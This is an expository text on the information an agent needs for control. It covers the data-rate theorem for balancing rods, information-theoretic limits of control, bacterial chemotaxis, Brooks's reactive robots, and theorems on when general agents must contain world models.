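Suppose the controller acts at regular steps, and that between steps the system multiplies errors in several independent directions by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The *data-rate theorem* gives the number of bits per step, R, that the channel must carry if any controller is to keep the errors from growing forever:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the directions in which |λᵢ| is greater than 1.

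A suitable controller exists above this threshold but not below it. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter published a version of the theorem in 2004. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the known results from systems without disturbances to noisy ones.

With one direction and no noise, the proof takes only a few lines. Let the state change from x to ax + u, where a is greater than 1 and u is the controller's action. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. A message of R bits can take at most 2ᴿ values, so it divides the interval into at most 2ᴿ pieces. At least one piece is no shorter than L/2ᴿ, and x may be in that piece. The dynamics then stretch it by a factor of a. The action u slides it along the line without shortening it. In the worst case, then, the controller's uncertainty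 after one step is at least

(a / 2ᴿ) × L.

If 2ᴿ is less than a, the uncertainty grows at every step whatever the controller does. If 2ᴿ is greater than a, the sensor can cut the interval into equal pieces, the controller can move the middle of the piece that contains the state to zero, and the uncertainty shrinks at every step.

Each bit can at most halve the uncertainty, so the controller needs more than one bit every time the error doubles. That means more than p/ln 2 bits per second, or about 4.5 for the 1-meter rod and 14.3 for the 10-centimeter rod. A sensor that reports only "left half" or "right half" every 0.2 seconds can keep the 1-meter rod up, because errors grow by a factor of 1.87 between reports. If it reports every 0.25 seconds, errors grow by a factor of 2.19, and the rod eventually falls.

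This is a stronger result than any in the tiger problem. The tiger agent could open a door without listening and accept a worse average outcome, but a controller cannot balance the stick with fewer bits than this minimum, however much it computes or however clever its design. An agent that has balanced the stick for an hour still needs as many bits in the next second as it did in the first.

But the requirement depends on the physical arrangement as well as the goal. Keeping a stick hanging down from the hand takes no information. A motor can keep even an upright stick balanced without information by shaking its pivot up and down fast enough, as the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951. The shaking follows a fixed pattern and uses no measurements. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the controller can only add a push, whereas the shaking changes the growth factor.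 An agent that can redesign its surroundings may therefore not need to gather the information.

### Counting the bits on a real pendulum

*Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) describes an experiment in which two propellers kept a real pendulum upright. The theorem's threshold for this pendulum was 10.56 bits per second, the same as for a point mass on an 18-centimeter rod. With transmission delays of up to 0.006 seconds, the controller kept the pendulum upright using messages that contained only 8.66 bits per second.

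The explanation is that the sensor sent a message only when the controller's error reached a set size. The controller could therefore infer the size of the error from a message's arrival, so the message itself needed fewer bits. When no message came, the controller could infer that the error was still small. The theorem's limit applies to all the information that reaches the controller, but the experimenters counted only the contents of the messages. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) reports a similar result on a laboratory pendulum when delays were short. With longer delays, a message's arrival time is a less precise guide to when the sensor sent it, so the contents have to carry more of the information.

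Practical codes often need more bits than the theorem requires. In *A Framework for Control System Design Subject to Average Data-Rate Constraints*, Silva, Derpich and Østergaard (2011) analyzed a simple family of codes that need at most 1.254 bits per measurement above the minimum. At ten measurements a second, that adds up to 12.5 bits per second, nearly three times the minimum for the 1-meter rod.

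### Staying up and staying steady

The theorem is about whether errors stay bounded, and a bounded error can still be very large. Suppose the sensor measures the 10-centimeter rod ten times a second, so that errors grow by a factor of 2.69 between measurements, and drafts add up to a further width w of uncertainty at each step. If the sensor can choose among m messages, the uncertainty before each measurement settles at

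w / (1 − 2.69/m).

With three messages, about 1.6 bits, this is 9.8w. It drops to 3.1w with four messages and 1.5w with eight, but it never falls below w, because the latest draft always comes after the last report. The first bits above the threshold therefore steady the stick much more than later ones, which barely help.

This calculation also assumes that no draft exceeds a fixed strength. If very strong drafts are rare but possible, one will eventually carry the stick outside every range the messages can describe. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) discusses how a fixed set of ranges can fail in such cases. The sensor and controller can recover by switching to wider ranges until they find the state again, then narrowing them.

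Unreliable channels are worse. If the channel loses more than about one message in seven at random, the average squared error for the 10-centimeter rod grows without limit, even if every message that arrives is perfectly precise. For the 1-meter rod, the limit is about half the messages. Longer runs of lost messages are less likely, but beyond these limits the squared error grows faster during a run than the probability of the run falls. Error-correcting codes help less here than with a file download, because the decoder may have to wait for more data while the rod keeps falling. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that on a broad class of noisy channels, the probability of a large error falls at best as a power of its size, so occasional large errors are unavoidable.

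People also take time to react, and Leong and Doyle use a typical delay of 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. In their model, every controller must amplify measurement errors at some frequency by at least e^(0.3p), the factor by which an error grows during the delay. This factor is about 2.6 for the 1-meter rod and 19 for the 10-centimeter rod, which fits the experience that a pencil is nearly impossible to balance on a fingertip.

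In their model, where the person looks also matters. A stick can swing so that one point on it stays nearly still, and someone watching that point may miss the movement. Looking at the middle of the 1-meter rod instead of the top raises the minimum amplification from 2.6 to about 15. The theorem requires 4.5 bits per second in both cases, because the stick and its growth rate are the same.

### When the controller doesn't know the stick

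So far the controller has known the dynamics exactly and needed information only about the state. But a learning agent may not know how long the stick is. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how uncertainty about the dynamics affects the number of bits required.

The interval argument gives an idea of how uncertainty about the rod's length affects the number of messages needed. Suppose the controller measures ten times a second and knows only that the rod is between about 7 and 16 centimeters long, which puts the growth factor between 2.19 and 3.19. To be safe, assume the factor can vary within that range from step to step. If the controller knew that the factor was 2.69, three messages would be enough. When it knows only the range, three messages fail in the worst case however they divide the interval, and four fail if they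 divide it equally. Four are enough if the outer pieces are narrower than the inner ones. The controller needs finer measurements far from the balance point because an error about the growth factor causes a larger error there in predicting where the rod will go next.

If the stick's length stays fixed, the controller can work it out by watching how the stick falls, and the requirement then returns to three messages. Learning how the stick behaves therefore reduces the information the controller needs about the stick's state from then on, but never to zero.

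### What one bit of sensing can do

The stick is a special case of a more general limit. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as the removal of disorder. They measure disorder by *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what state a system is in. A system that is equally likely to be in any of four states has an entropy of 2 bits. Their result is

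ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller can remove with a sensor, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without one. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the controller's reading gives about the state.

In the simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller gains nothing from flipping, since the switch's position is just as uncertain afterward. A controller that looks first gets one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, which removes one bit of entropy. If the controller also had a button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it could do this without looking, but the reset would use some energy.

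Under blind control, the stick's dynamics add log₂ a bits of entropy at every step. The controller has to collect at least that much information per step to keep the entropy from growing, which is the same threshold as in the data-rate theorem. The bound also applies to nonlinear systems. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple chaotic system and used measurements to hold it near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150. The erratic motion returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

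The common summary of the bound, "each bit of sensing is worth at most one bit of control", is true only against a particular baseline. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One lever moves the marble to cup 1 if it is in cup 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it alone. A second lever moves it to cup 1 if it is in cup 3 or 4, to cup 3 if it is in cup 1, and to cup 4 if it is in cup 2. Pulling either lever without knowing where the marble is reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. An agent that learns whether the marble is in cups 1 and 2 or cups 3 and 4 can always bring it to cup 1, which reduces the entropy to zero, so one bit of information improves the result by 1.5 bits.

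The bound still holds because ΔH_open is the most that blind control could remove from any starting distribution. If the marble were equally likely to be in cup 1 or 2 and never in the others, the first lever would remove one bit. Adding the sensor's one bit gives a bound of two bits. Touchette and Lloyd explain this baseline in the longer of their two papers. An agent therefore can't tell from the number of bits alone how much a sensor will help in its present situation.

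A controller can also fall short of this limit by misusing what it learns. Touchette and Lloyd consider one that measures an error and subtracts the measurement. Suppose the error and the sensor's noise both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with a variance of 1. The reading then contains half a bit of information about the error. If the controller subtracts the full reading, it replaces the original error with the sensor's noise, so the variance is still 1. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls to 0.5, the lowest that half a bit allows. With a noise variance of 4, subtracting the full reading would raise the error's variance to 4, four times what it would be if the controller did nothing.

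Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a stick lying on the floor is in a very orderly state. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes later work by Delvenne and Sandberg that extended the analysis from entropy to a wide range of cost functions, which can represent what the agent is trying to achieve.

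### Dividing a limited capacity

Most agents have to watch more than one thing. In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Sims (2003) proposed modeling people as agents whose actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. They may respond slowly or imprecisely to freely available news, because taking it in uses capacity that could go to something else. Sims found that in standard economic models this limit acts much like noisy data or a cost of changing one's behavior.

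Suppose an agent tracks two independent Gaussian quantities with variances of 16 and 1, and wants the smallest total squared error. For a Gaussian quantity, each bit can at most divide the variance by four. If r₁ bits go to the first and r₂ to the second, the best possible total is

16/4^r₁ + 1/4^r₂.

The agent should give a single bit entirely to the first quantity, which leaves 4 + 1 = 5. Splitting it equally would leave 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. A second bit should also go to the first quantity, which brings both variances to 1. From then on the two are equally uncertain, so any further capacity should be shared equally. Three bits therefore split into 2.5 and 0.5, which leaves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a split of 2 and 1 would leave 1.25. (Half a bit is possible because a reading can be vague, like the noisy one in the previous example, or because the agent can encode many readings together.)

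Each additional bit reduces the error by much less than the one before. The total error falls from 17 to 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 as the agent gets its first four bits, so the first bit removes 12 units and the fourth only half a unit. If acquiring each whole bit were as bad for the agent as 2 units of error, it should acquire two and stop.

The result also depends on what the agent cares about. If errors in the second quantity mattered 64 times as much, the agent should treat that quantity's variance as 64 and give it the first bit. Two agents with different goals can therefore both benefit from a bigger channel but use it to watch different things. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why firms may adjust prices quickly to conditions in their own market but slowly to changes in monetary policy. Conditions in their own market usually vary more, so firms give them most of their attention.

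The division by four depends on squared errors and Gaussian quantities. Sims points out in *Rational Inattention* that economists had often assumed Gaussian uncertainty in problems where it is not the best use of a limited channel. In his example of a person deciding how much to save, he instead derives the best form of uncertainty from the person's utility function.

### When more reports make knowledge older

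Sending too much through a channel can also leave an agent with outdated information. In 2012 Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser studied this using the *age of information*, the time since the sensor took the newest measurement that has reached the agent. If a report describes the stick as it was 0.3 seconds before the report arrived, the age is 0.3 seconds on arrival and grows until a newer report arrives.

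In their simplest model, reports start at random times, wait in a queue, and go through one at a time, oldest first. Transmission times are also random, with an average of 1/μ. The *load* ρ is the rate at which the sensor produces reports divided by the rate at which the channel can send them. The average age is then

(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The term 1/ρ is large when reports are rare, and the last term is large when the queue is long. At a load of 10%, the average age is 11 transmission times. It falls to a minimum of about 3.5 at a load of 53%, then rises to 10 at a load of 90% and 100 at a load of 99%. A channel that is busy nearly all the time delivers more reports than one that is busy half the time, but the agent's information is much older.

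The delay comes from sending reports that newer ones have already made useless. If each new report replaces whatever the channel is sending, the average age in this model becomes (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ), and sending reports more often always lowers it. This works when only the present state matters, but an agent that is still learning the dynamics may want the older reports too.

A given age matters more when the world changes faster. If a transmission takes 0.1 seconds on average, the lowest average age in the first model is about 0.35 seconds. In that time, an error grows about threefold for the 1-meter rod and more than thirtyfold for the 10-centimeter rod.

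Even without a queue, each update may use money or energy. *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information* (Ferguson and Kleinrock, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between spending these resources on updates and acting on stale information. In a simple case, each update uses an amount c, and the loss per second from stale information is k times its age. An agent that updates every T seconds then loses an average of c/T + kT/2 per second, which is lowest when T = √(2c/k). If c becomes four times as large, the agent should wait twice as long between updates. For the stick, where the loss grows exponentially with age, the agent has much less room to lengthen the interval. If the loss is proportional to an error that grows like the 1-meter rod's, making c four times as large lengthens the best interval by less than 0.45 seconds, however long the interval was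 before.

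## Agents that store very little: a bacterium and Brooks's robots

Balancing a 1-meter rod takes at least 4.5 bits of information per second. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with about a hundredth of a bit per second and a memory of about ten seconds. It has no brain or map, and at any moment its senses give it almost no information about whether it is heading toward food or away from it. Since it still finds food, successful action may need much less knowledge than the earlier cases suggest.

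### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* alternates between *runs*, in which it swims roughly straight for about a second, and *tumbles*, in which it turns to a new and largely random direction. It can't steer toward food, but it tends to run for longer when the concentration of a nutrient is rising. Runs toward the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts toward the food. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

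The cell compares the present concentration with the recent one because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends. Random buffeting turns it around before it could detect a reliable difference between them (Endres, 2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*). Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this comparison over time in 1972 with a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a uniform solution that contained more nutrient than before. The cells tumbled less for a while, as if they were swimming up a gradient.

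The memory is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, whose activity makes the cell tumble. When the nutrient concentration rises, this activity drops within a fraction of a second. A slower process then attaches small chemical tags to the receptors, which brings the activity back to its usual level over about ten seconds. The tags record the recent concentration, and the enzyme's activity reflects how far the present concentration differs from it. After a minute at a new concentration, the cell tumbles about as often as it did before and has no record of how the concentration changed to reach that level.

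### A hundredth of a bit per second

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cell obtains and how fast it climbs. To calculate the information rate, they tracked swimming cells to see how quickly the concentration changes along a typical path. They also fixed 442 cells in place, raised and lowered the nutrient concentration by 10%, and recorded the response of the enzyme. Finally, they measured how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated by itself in 262 cells at a constant concentration. In shallow gradients, the result was

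information rate ≈ 0.22 × steepness² bits per second,

where the steepness is the fractional change in concentration per millimeter. The gradients in their swimming experiments had a steepness of 0.1 to 0.4, which gives 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second. In the shallowest one, a cell swimming straight toward the food meets an increase of only about 0.2% each second.

To know before each tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling, the cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second. It can climb with far less because a slight bias in the length of its runs adds up. The same paper derives the fastest that any run-and-tumble swimmer can climb when it receives I bits per second:

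climbing speed / swimming speed ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

Here D measures how quickly random buffeting turns the cell, and F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. At a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell can climb at no more than about 6% of its swimming speed. The real cells climbed at about 66% of their limit, so at this information rate they would advance at about 4% of their swimming speed. They would take about 18 minutes to climb one millimeter, compared with 44 seconds for a cell that knew the way and could swim straight there.

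The formula has no threshold like the one in the data-rate theorem. A stick controller that gets too few bits drops the stick, but a bacterium that gets fewer bits just climbs more slowly, because its mistakes don't grow. A one-second run in the wrong direction takes it about 20 micrometers off course, and a later run can make up the distance. This is part of the reason the cell can manage with so little information.

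### Why the cell doesn't gather more

Nutrient molecules reach a cell's receptors at random, which limits how accurately any cell can sense a gradient. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found that *E. coli* falls far short of it.

At a nutrient concentration of 1 micromolar, they estimate that about 120,000 molecules reach the cell's sensor every second. The cell keeps its direction for about 1.2 seconds, in which time a perfect counter would register about 143,000 molecules. Random variation in that count is about 0.26%, similar to the change in concentration on a run straight up the shallowest gradient, so even a perfect counter would get a noisy but useful signal. In very shallow gradients, the real cells captured at most about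 1.4% of the available information and lost the rest to noise in their own signaling. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, where even a poor sensor does fairly well. The journal version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (Kamino, 2026), reports the same hundredfold shortfall.

This slows the cell less than proportionally, because the speed limit grows with the square root of the information rate. A hundred times more information would raise the limit by at most a factor of ten. Endres reports that in the group's simulations, an ideal cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster than a real one.

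Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cell does not sense more accurately. Its receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect several nutrients at once. A more accurate sensor might also use more energy or material than the extra speed is worth. Nobody yet knows which explanation is right. They propose measuring individual cells and mutants. If some come closer to the limit, that would suggest that greater accuracy is possible but takes too many resources or conflicts with other needs.

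Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that the way the cell moves also protects it from noise. Errors in sensing make some runs too long and others too short, and in a shallow gradient these errors average out. He contrasts this with the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which is big enough to compare concentrations across its body and then choose a direction. If it misjudges the gradient, it goes the wrong way, and in experiments its accuracy depends closely on how noisy the signal is. Endres assumes the errors are small and independent, so his argument doesn't imply that a bacterium could climb a gradient with no information.

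### What information costs in energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A cell that replaces old records with new ones must erase the old ones, so this minimum applies to it too.

The energy needed is tiny even for a bacterium. One molecule of ATP, which powers much of a cell's machinery, releases enough energy to erase about 28 bits at Landauer's minimum. At a hundredth of a bit per second, one molecule would last more than 45 minutes.

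Real sensing uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated that a synapse in a blowfly's eye used about 10,000 ATP molecules to transmit one bit, and a light-sensitive cell used at least a million. These figures are about 280,000 and 28 million times Landauer's minimum. Much of the energy goes to pumping ions back across the cell membrane after they have carried a signal. Because the biological machinery uses this energy, we can learn little from Landauer's minimum alone about how much energy an animal needs to gain knowledge.

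The kind of information also matters. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system that responds to a changing signal and so carries some information about it in its own state. Some of this information helps to predict the signal's next value, and the rest concerns only the past. They call the useless part "nostalgia" and proved that it equals the energy wasted when the signal changes:

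wasted energy / kT = information about the present signal − information about the next signal

In this formula, information is measured in natural units, and one bit equals ln 2 of them. Suppose a signal has two values and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, like the tiger that changes doors. A system that records the current value perfectly has one bit of information about the present but only about 0.53 bits about the next step. The other 0.47 bits don't help predict the next step, and they waste about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time. If the signal were a fresh coin toss at every step, the whole bit would be useless for prediction. An agent that has to remember something can therefore waste less energy if what it remembers helps it predict.

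The formula gives only a lower bound on the total waste, which is a weaker claim than "remembering wastes energy". In the simple models of *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018), useless memory accounts for all of the waste when the signal changes extremely slowly, but not in general. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) describes model cells that predict a signal better when they use energy to exploit their memory of it. Still and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't influence the signal. A bacterium's own swimming produces the changes it senses, so their result can't be applied directly to chemotaxis.

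### Robots that use the world as their model

Around 1970, researchers at SRI in California built a robot called Shakey that relied heavily on stored knowledge. A computer turned the robot's camera images into logical statements about the room, used those statements to plan a series of actions, and sent the robot to carry out the plan. This worked because the researchers had prepared the rooms so that the walls were plain and well lit, the baseboards were dark, and the only objects were large painted blocks and wedges.

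In the 1980s, engineers tried a similar approach outdoors with a self-driving vehicle for the US defense research agency DARPA. They wanted to build a three-dimensional model of the road from camera images and plan a path along it, but the models were sometimes absurdly wrong. Two teams then stopped building the model and wrote programs that found the part of the image that looked like road and steered to stay on it. Both vehicles drove along roads this way.

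Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, concluded from work like this that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough has less need for a copy. A stored map, like a belief about a moving tiger, starts to go out of date as soon as the robot makes it.

Brooks built his robots in layers, a design he called the *subsumption architecture*. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and others make it follow walls or explore. Each layer connects sensors directly to motors. The layers all run at the same time, and higher ones can override lower ones. No central program combines the sensor readings into a picture of the room or makes a plan.

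Brooks and his student Jonathan Connell used these ideas in the late 1980s to build Herbert, a robot that roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans. A History of AI, a blog, notes that its modules sent each other no messages. One module found a can with a laser and drove the robot up to it. The arm started to reach when the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert took it just as if it had found the can itself. Herbert didn't need to store the fact that it had found a can, because the arm could use the stopped wheels as a sign of that, although wheels can also stop for other reasons.

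Brooks objected to complete, objective models and to explicit representations of goals, but not to all stored information. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after his best-known paper, quotes his later reply to critics that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world".

### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

People sometimes use the same kind of shortcut. A fielder can catch a ball by using the *gaze heuristic*, a name popularized by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder watches it and runs so that the angle of gaze stays the same. This is much simpler than calculating where the ball will land from its speed, direction and spin, and from the wind.

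Suppose the ball is h meters above eye level and the fielder sees it at an angle α above the horizontal. The point directly below the ball is h/tan α meters away. If α stays constant, this distance shrinks to zero as the ball falls, so the fielder and the ball arrive at the same place. At 45°, for example, the point is 20 meters away when h is 20 and 2 meters away when h is 2. A gust of wind changes the angle, and the fielder corrects that change without needing to know about the wind.

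A constant angle doesn't work while the ball is still rising. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a rule for the whole flight. For a person standing where the ball will land, and ignoring air resistance,

tan α = gt / 2v,

where t is the time since the ball was hit, v is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders in 1996 and found that they ran at speeds that kept the rate close to steady.

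The fielder doesn't need to know the formula, but the rule works only because of how balls move under gravity. The rule contains some knowledge of those dynamics, in a form useful for one task and almost nothing else.

### Where constant sensing is not enough

The bacterium, Herbert and the fielder all need less memory and prediction because they sense continually. This works when the agent can tell from its current observation what to do next, respond in time, and correct its mistakes.

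This approach fails when something important is out of sight. Herbert could respond to a can in front of it, but it kept no record that would let it return to one it had passed an hour earlier. Another of Brooks's students, Maja Matarić, had a robot called Toto return to places it had visited. Toto also had a layered design, but it built a map of landmarks as it explored. It needed the map because it had to find a particular place rather than any suitable object, and its sensors couldn't detect that place from across the building.

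Delay causes a different problem. Suppose the water in a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, and someone keeps turning the tap in proportion to how wrong the temperature feels. If they correct more than about 16% of the error per second, the water will swing between too hot and too cold, further each time. (In general, the limit is π/2 divided by the delay.) They can correct faster if they remember how far they have turned the tap in the last ten seconds and have a model of the shower to predict what that will do.

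When a mistake is irreversible, an agent has to recognize the danger while it still has time to avoid it. A car traveling at 30 meters per second and braking at 7 meters per second squared takes about 64 meters to stop. If fog limits the driver's view to 40 meters, she has to know what is beyond that or slow to below 24 meters per second, even if she reacts instantly. Slowing down lets her drive safely without that knowledge, but the trip takes longer.

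An agent that reacts only to what it senses now can also fail to reach distant goals. A robot that always heads straight for a light will get stuck behind a U-shaped wall, because the way out leads away from the light. It may not need a full map to escape, though. In 1987 Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov described a robot that knows its own position and the goal's and detects walls by touch. When a wall blocks it, it stores where it hit the wall and follows the wall until it crosses its original straight path closer to the goal. On a flat surface with a finite number of obstacles, this robot always reaches the goal if a route exists, although its path can be very long. A few stored numbers are therefore enough for one distant goal, but agents that can reach many different long-range goals provably must learn a world model.

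In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a reactive neural network that controls two-armed wheeled robots. It chooses actions from camera images and a written command, without predicting what the cameras will show next. It could clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes in a home that was not in its training data. But the robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill it had to wipe up, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. The company suggested that more memory would help with tasks such as remembering where objects are stored.

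π0.5 keeps little information about the present, but its billions of learned parameters contain a great deal about how to act in a home. Some of that may amount to an implicit world model. Evolution supplied the equivalent for the bacterium, and engineers supplied it for Herbert.

An agent that has to learn its own rules may need to seek more information than it will use later. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated agents learning a task loosely based on chemotaxis. Agents that only pursued the goal sometimes settled on bad habits, because they never saw the observations that would have corrected them. Agents that only explored built accurate models but spent effort learning details that didn't help them reach the goal. Agents that did both found good behavior from relatively little experience, and their models were useful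 though incomplete and partly wrong.

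## What a general-purpose agent must have learned: the world-model theorem

A bacterium and a can-collecting robot manage with little knowledge partly because each has only one job. An agent with many jobs may need a world model. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The theorem it proves is much weaker than the title, which people still quote as if it settled the matter.

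### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state, since choosing responses at random can't make the outcome more predictable. They called this fixed assignment of responses to states a model of the system.

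Suppose someone wants to keep the light in a room constant all day. They could measure the daylight and adjust a lamp to make up the difference, or close the shutters and leave the lamp on. The second method does the same thing in all weather, yet it counts as a model of the weather under Conant and Ashby's definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a policy can satisfy this definition even if it assigns the same action to every state.

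In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a fix. His regulator sees some data, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which of many games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, a summary that allows the best play in all of them must contain the belief state that the data support. A regulator with only one game to play might not need that information.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

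Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also start from an agent with many goals, but they ask what it must have learned about its world's dynamics. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in a certain state, now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is several of these in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A *composite goal* joins sequential goals with "or", so the agent needs to complete only one of them. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. Which it should try depends on how difficult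 the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

The agent can be imperfect. Its *failure rate* δ is measured relative to the best possible policy for each goal, so if that policy would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every composite goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned, how it works inside or whether it plans.

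They prove that someone who knows only how the agent acts when given each goal can estimate every transition probability P in its world. The estimate P̂ has an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with no failures, this bound is √(0.5/(n − 1)). The error is then at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201, so halving it takes about four times the depth. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, an agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but depth 501 still guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

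### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to know how likely the door is to open. The observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Turn left first, then push the door 25 times, with the door opening at most 15 times.
- Turn right first, then push the door 25 times, with the door opening more than 15 times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only choose the likelier option, and its first turn shows which option it chose.

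The observer asks the same question with every number from 0 to 25 in place of 15. If the door opens 60% of the time, the chance of at most 14 openings is 41%, so a good robot turns right when the number is 14. The chance of at most 15 openings is 58%, so it turns left when the number is 15. The switch at 15 out of 25 gives an estimate of 0.6. The robot never has to push the door during the questioning, because the observer only needs to see its first turn. The depth is 51, one for the turn and two for each of the 25 pushes, since each time the robot must first get to the door and push it and then see the right result.

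An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.3, it may choose the less likely option as long as that option is at least 70% as likely as the other. In this example it can switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate falls between 0.56 and 0.64. The observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

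Rare events are harder to detect this way. If the door opens less than about 2.7% of the time, it will more likely than not stay shut through all 25 pushes. The robot will then turn left at every number, including 0, so the observer can't tell a door that opens 1% of the time from one that never opens. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

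### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, enough to try each action in each state about 5 to 100 times on average.

The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10. For the most experienced agents it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. Increasing the depth from 200 to 600 barely reduced the error at any level of experience, presumably because the method was already recovering the agents' own mistakes. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well as long as the agents did well on average.

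The agents in the experiment were model-based by design, meaning each one built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behavior alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent that wasn't designed to build a model would still have learned one.

### Agents with one goal or one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals must all be reached at the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It should turn left if turning left succeeds with probability 0.9 and turning right with probability 0.8, and also if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. An observer who sees it turn left can't put any limit on either probability.

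The agent's choices still contain some information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much an observer learns from an optimal policy for a single reward function. The observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The world has n states and m actions, and a policy picks one action in each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

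Nearly every possible world has exactly one optimal policy, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of worlds. The shares are equal because of a symmetry: if two actions in some state exchange their effects, the optimal policy exchanges those actions too. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ, which is worth

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits. A full transition table for the same world contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free numbers, since the last of the 20 probabilities for each state and action follows from the other 19. The policy therefore carries about a fortieth of a bit for each free number in the table.

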